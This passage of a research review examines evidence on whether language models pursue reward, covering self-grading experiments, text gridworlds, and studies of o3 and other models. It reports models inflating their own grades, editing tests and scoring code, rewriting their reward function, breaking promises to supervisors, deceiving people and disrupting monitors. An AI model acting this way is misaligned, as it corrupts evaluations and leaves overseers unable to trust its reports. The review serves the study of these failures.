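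Decoupled approval, Q-learning and MONA all work by controlling which behavior training strengthens, whatever the network represents. They don't require the agent to pursue reward, so they remain useful if Turner is right.

A method that removes the gain in reward doesn't address the motive of the agents that Pope and Byrnes describe, which may interfere with the reward process to protect values they have already learned. These agents resemble the change-considering agent, which judged its later behavior by its present reward function. A trained agent judges by its learned values instead, and its designers can't read those off the code. To make the agent indifferent to correction, they would have to make it indifferent to changes in those values. Proofs about the reward function don't show how to train a network to have that indifference.

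A system that seeks reward fits the formal model much better, provided the designers have closed every route to reward that they don't want. But a system that wants its developers to deploy it could still gain by influencing their decision, even if tampering with its reward no longer helped it. Potemkin work is also possible without tampering, because an AI can earn a high score through the route the designers permitted if the grader can't tell good safety research from bad.

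## Experiments with language models that can affect their own scores

Some training methods have language models criticize or grade their own answers. If the grade becomes the reward, the model controls its reward directly, without having to reach a parameter tile or cover a camera. The ordinary agent in MONA's programming task had some of this control because it wrote the tests for its own code. Researchers have also observed models editing the code that scores them.

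These results bear on the dispute over learned goals only if they distinguish a model whose goal is reward from a model with a habit that reward reinforced. The first should change its behavior when it comes to believe that something else earns the reward, while the second should keep behaving as before.

### A model that grades its own answers

The experiment closest to the theory is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, where David Demitri Africa and Hans Ethan Ting first prove when controlling a measurement beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent observes. One action manipulates the measurement, always brings an expected reward of 1 and is available in every state. Any action that does the task brings at most r, which is less than 1. If a reward one step later counts γ times as much, manipulating at every step is worth

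1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No policy can do better. An agent that does the task now gets at most r for this step, and even if it behaves optimally from then on, its total is at most

r + γ/(1 − γ).

Manipulating is worth at least 1 − r more than doing the task for one step, so the optimal agent always manipulates. With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, for example, manipulating is worth 10 and doing the task for one step is worth at most 9.8.

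The result holds even when γ is 0, so myopia gives no protection here. But it depends heavily on the proof's assumptions that the agent gives up nothing by manipulating its reward and benefits immediately. These assumptions are realistic for a model that writes its own grade. On the board with the rocks and the diamond, by contrast, the agent had to make a detour to the parameter tile, which wasn't worthwhile in a short episode.

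Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
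| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade pays.

On summarization, the reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The models' grades for their own summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades affected the reward and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where they didn't. If accuracy in the Honest condition was also about 0.20, the models gave themselves about 0.75 there and about 0.97 in the Selfgrade condition. Rewarding high grades would then have raised them by about 0.2, and worse summaries would account for most of the remaining difference between the two gaps.

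The 0.55 is hard to interpret because the external score for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text, and a good one-sentence summary may share few. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, self-grades that did not affect the model's reward showed almost no inflation.

When the model's grades for its own work determined its reward, they exceeded its accuracy by only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation attractive earlier in training. A simpler explanation is that the gap may be smaller only because the film review task was easier. Grades can't exceed accuracy by more than 1 minus the accuracy, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has a gap of exactly 0.20.

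Cutting the link between grade and reward works for the same reason as decoupled approval. In the Honest condition, the grade has no effect on the reward, so training doesn't, on average, favor any grade over another. Consistent with this, cutting the link removed the inflation that training had caused, but not the overconfidence the models already had.

The experiment doesn't show that the models were pursuing reward, because training in the Selfgrade condition reinforced high grades directly. That would work even on a model with no concept of reward. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right in this condition while inflating its grades. This accuracy was probably left over from before the training, since correct answers earned no reward. Africa and Ting suggest instead that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. To test for motive, researchers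 would have to tell the trained models that low grades now earn reward and see whether they start giving low grades.

The experiment also tested only two small models, and Africa and Ting say that larger ones might resist inflating their grades or do it less visibly. A model that understands its situation might also inflate grades that don't affect its reward, because people may read them when deciding whether to deploy it. Because the experiment asked the models for a grade, it doesn't test whether a model would look for a way to influence its reward without being offered one.

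### The gridworlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the nine environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and let language models play them. The prompt contains the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but doesn't mention the goal or the reward. For each environment, they recorded the observed reward and a hidden score that corresponds to the intended reward.

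Only one environment, Tomato Watering, is about tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes all of them look watered, which is reward input tampering. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present, although the designers never want the agent to take it. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows on a track and can collect it by stepping back and forth instead of completing laps. These last two have badly specified rewards. The table gives the average observed reward, followed by the hidden score:

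| Model | Tomato Watering | Absent Supervisor | Boat Race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 / 3.6 | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 / 3.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 / 5.0 | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 / 3.8 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

In Tomato Watering, three of the four models observed two to four times as much reward as they had earned by watering. Çağatan and Zhao call this consistent with exploiting the observation channel. However, the models had no information about the reward, so they can't have known that going to the bucket would increase the reward they observed. They may have gone to it because they thought it was useful.

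In the environment with the off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41, about the maximum, because it didn't resist interruption. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Someone who saw only the score might think the agent accepts shutdown.

The models' behavior in Absent Supervisor doesn't look like reward-seeking either, because they took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that knew the rules and wanted reward would take it only when the supervisor was away.

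The missing instructions explain part of the poor results. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. It still did worse than the Thinking version, which completed laps without being told to.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the environments. Before training, the models scored near the minimum, and the gap between the observed reward and the hidden score appeared only later. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although that run stopped before training had fully settled. In Boat Race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory,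 and more detailed credit for individual steps didn't change this.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, in which a competent model settles on the first rewarding strategy it finds and never tries the safe one. Their figures for Boat Race suggest another explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps and 22 by stepping back and forth, so even a model that had tried both would have had little reason to prefer laps.

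The training therefore shows how a language model learns to exploit a bad reward function, but not whether it learns to tamper, because the four environments didn't include Tomato Watering. No one changed the reward afterward to see whether the models' behavior would change with it.

### From flattery to editing the reward function

An earlier experiment did involve reward function tampering in the strict sense. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, beginning with flattery. In a new environment, some of these models rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases. Retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the behavior, and neither did training them to be harmless.

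Editing the reward function had never earned these models any reward, so training must have taught them something more general than repeating a rewarded action. That could be a desire for reward or a general habit of getting around whatever check is in view. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the result striking but objects that ordinary training may never produce such a sequence of tasks. The study showed that models can learn to tamper this way, but not that they would under natural conditions. More evidence has since come from models that developers trained for ordinary use.

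### Cheating on tests that pay nothing

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested models on software and research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) says that models changed the tests or the scoring code, looked up reference answers, or used other loopholes to raise their scores. An early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

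METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. The tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different. The figures are probably too low, because when METR compared its two ways of finding cases on an older model, each missed some that the other had found.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this behavior. After o3 had planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also added instructions to the prompt of a task on which o3 usually cheated, and ran each version 20 times:

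| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| A request to solve the task in the intended way | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so the differences between the rows mean little. But none of the instructions stopped the behavior in most runs.

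METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations. Its behavior is therefore evidence of what it learned in training, presumably in similar environments. It may have learned to want high scores and treated the evaluation like more training. Or it may have learned to get around automatic checks, and done so again because the evaluation's checks looked familiar. In many runs of one task, o3 wrote code to read the answers to some programming problems, although the task didn't provide them. This looks like a routine learned in training, but a model seeking a high score could make the same mistake.

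In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else models learn when they learn to cheat. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Joseph Rogero's 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

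A remedy called inoculation prompting was more successful. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so a model that hacks is following instructions. The reason this works is not well understood, and later research found gaps in the method, but it is relevant to Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever produced the behavior. The model learns different things from the same hack and the same reward depending on whether it was given the instruction, so what it learns depends on more than which actions earned the reward.

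Newer models still cheat on tests, using more elaborate methods. Rogero cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. In a study by Cursor, which makes a code editor, another model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution for 63% of the programming problems it solved. Looking up an answer doesn't alter the scoring process, so these figures are better evidence of gaming than of tampering.

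Results differ on whether more capable models cheat more. In two of the benchmarks Rogero reviews, they generally did, with exceptions for one developer's models in each case, while in a third they cheated less. Using another benchmark, Kunvar Thaman found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may do so on harder versions. These models may be cheating to pass when honest work fails, or out of a habit that appears only when they are stuck. Their explanations don't show which is right, since Thaman found that models often describe an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

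In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents attacked to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

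### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test of motive so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The researchers change the model's beliefs about the grader and observe whether its behavior changes too.

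Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it predicted that graders would reward this choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader has a certain preference. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't learn the behavior by imitation.

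A model's motive can still be unclear. If a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in program code and starts using them, it may be doing so to satisfy the grader, or because it has inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early tests. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

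They solve this by setting the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If R₁ is the rate of double quotation marks in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second, the gap is

ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to changes when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

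Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. They suspect its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean toward the grader.

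They then applied the method to saved versions of o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. In the other, the two preferences were reversed. The table gives the share of runs with a broken promise, and the gap that follows from these shares:

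| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A habit of finishing tasks can't explain the second row. The late version kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the leadership wanted the task done. A second test, where the model could falsify reports, had a similar result.

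Most of the change in the late version was toward honesty. Before reading any documents, it already broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. This is consistent with Redwood Research's suggestion that developers could steer a reward-seeking system by telling it truthfully what they reward. But such a system would be honest only while it expected honesty to be rewarded.

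Højmark and colleagues also tested three neutral features of code, including the choice of quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws against each other in pairs, which took 36 copies of each saved version. On average across 14 programming tests, the late version sided with the grader more strongly than the early one in every pair that included the grader. This increase was clear in some tests but uncertain in others. Pairs without the grader changed little, so the late version wasn't simply better at absorbing documents.

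Højmark and colleagues also applied this measure to two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, in which the models learned to change the files that tested their code. They gave the trained models and the originals the same documents about programming style. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the trained version. The documents didn't mention test files, so learning to tamper with tests had also made the models follow the grader on matters unrelated to the tests, which a narrow habit of editing files wouldn't do.

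This is better evidence of reward-seeking than the cheating on benchmarks, but it doesn't meet Turner's test, which requires a system to try to influence the reward signal itself. The late version of o3 followed what it believed the grader preferred, and it couldn't change the grader in these tests. The measure also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its values.

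The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. A model may recall an implanted belief when asked about it but not use it in a task, as when Nik Khah's models identified an inverted source and then chose the wrong option. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the reason may be that the documents failed to instill the belief.

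Researchers have also looked for internal signs that models represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training. This suggests that the model had been using that representation to earn reward, rather than acting only from habit.
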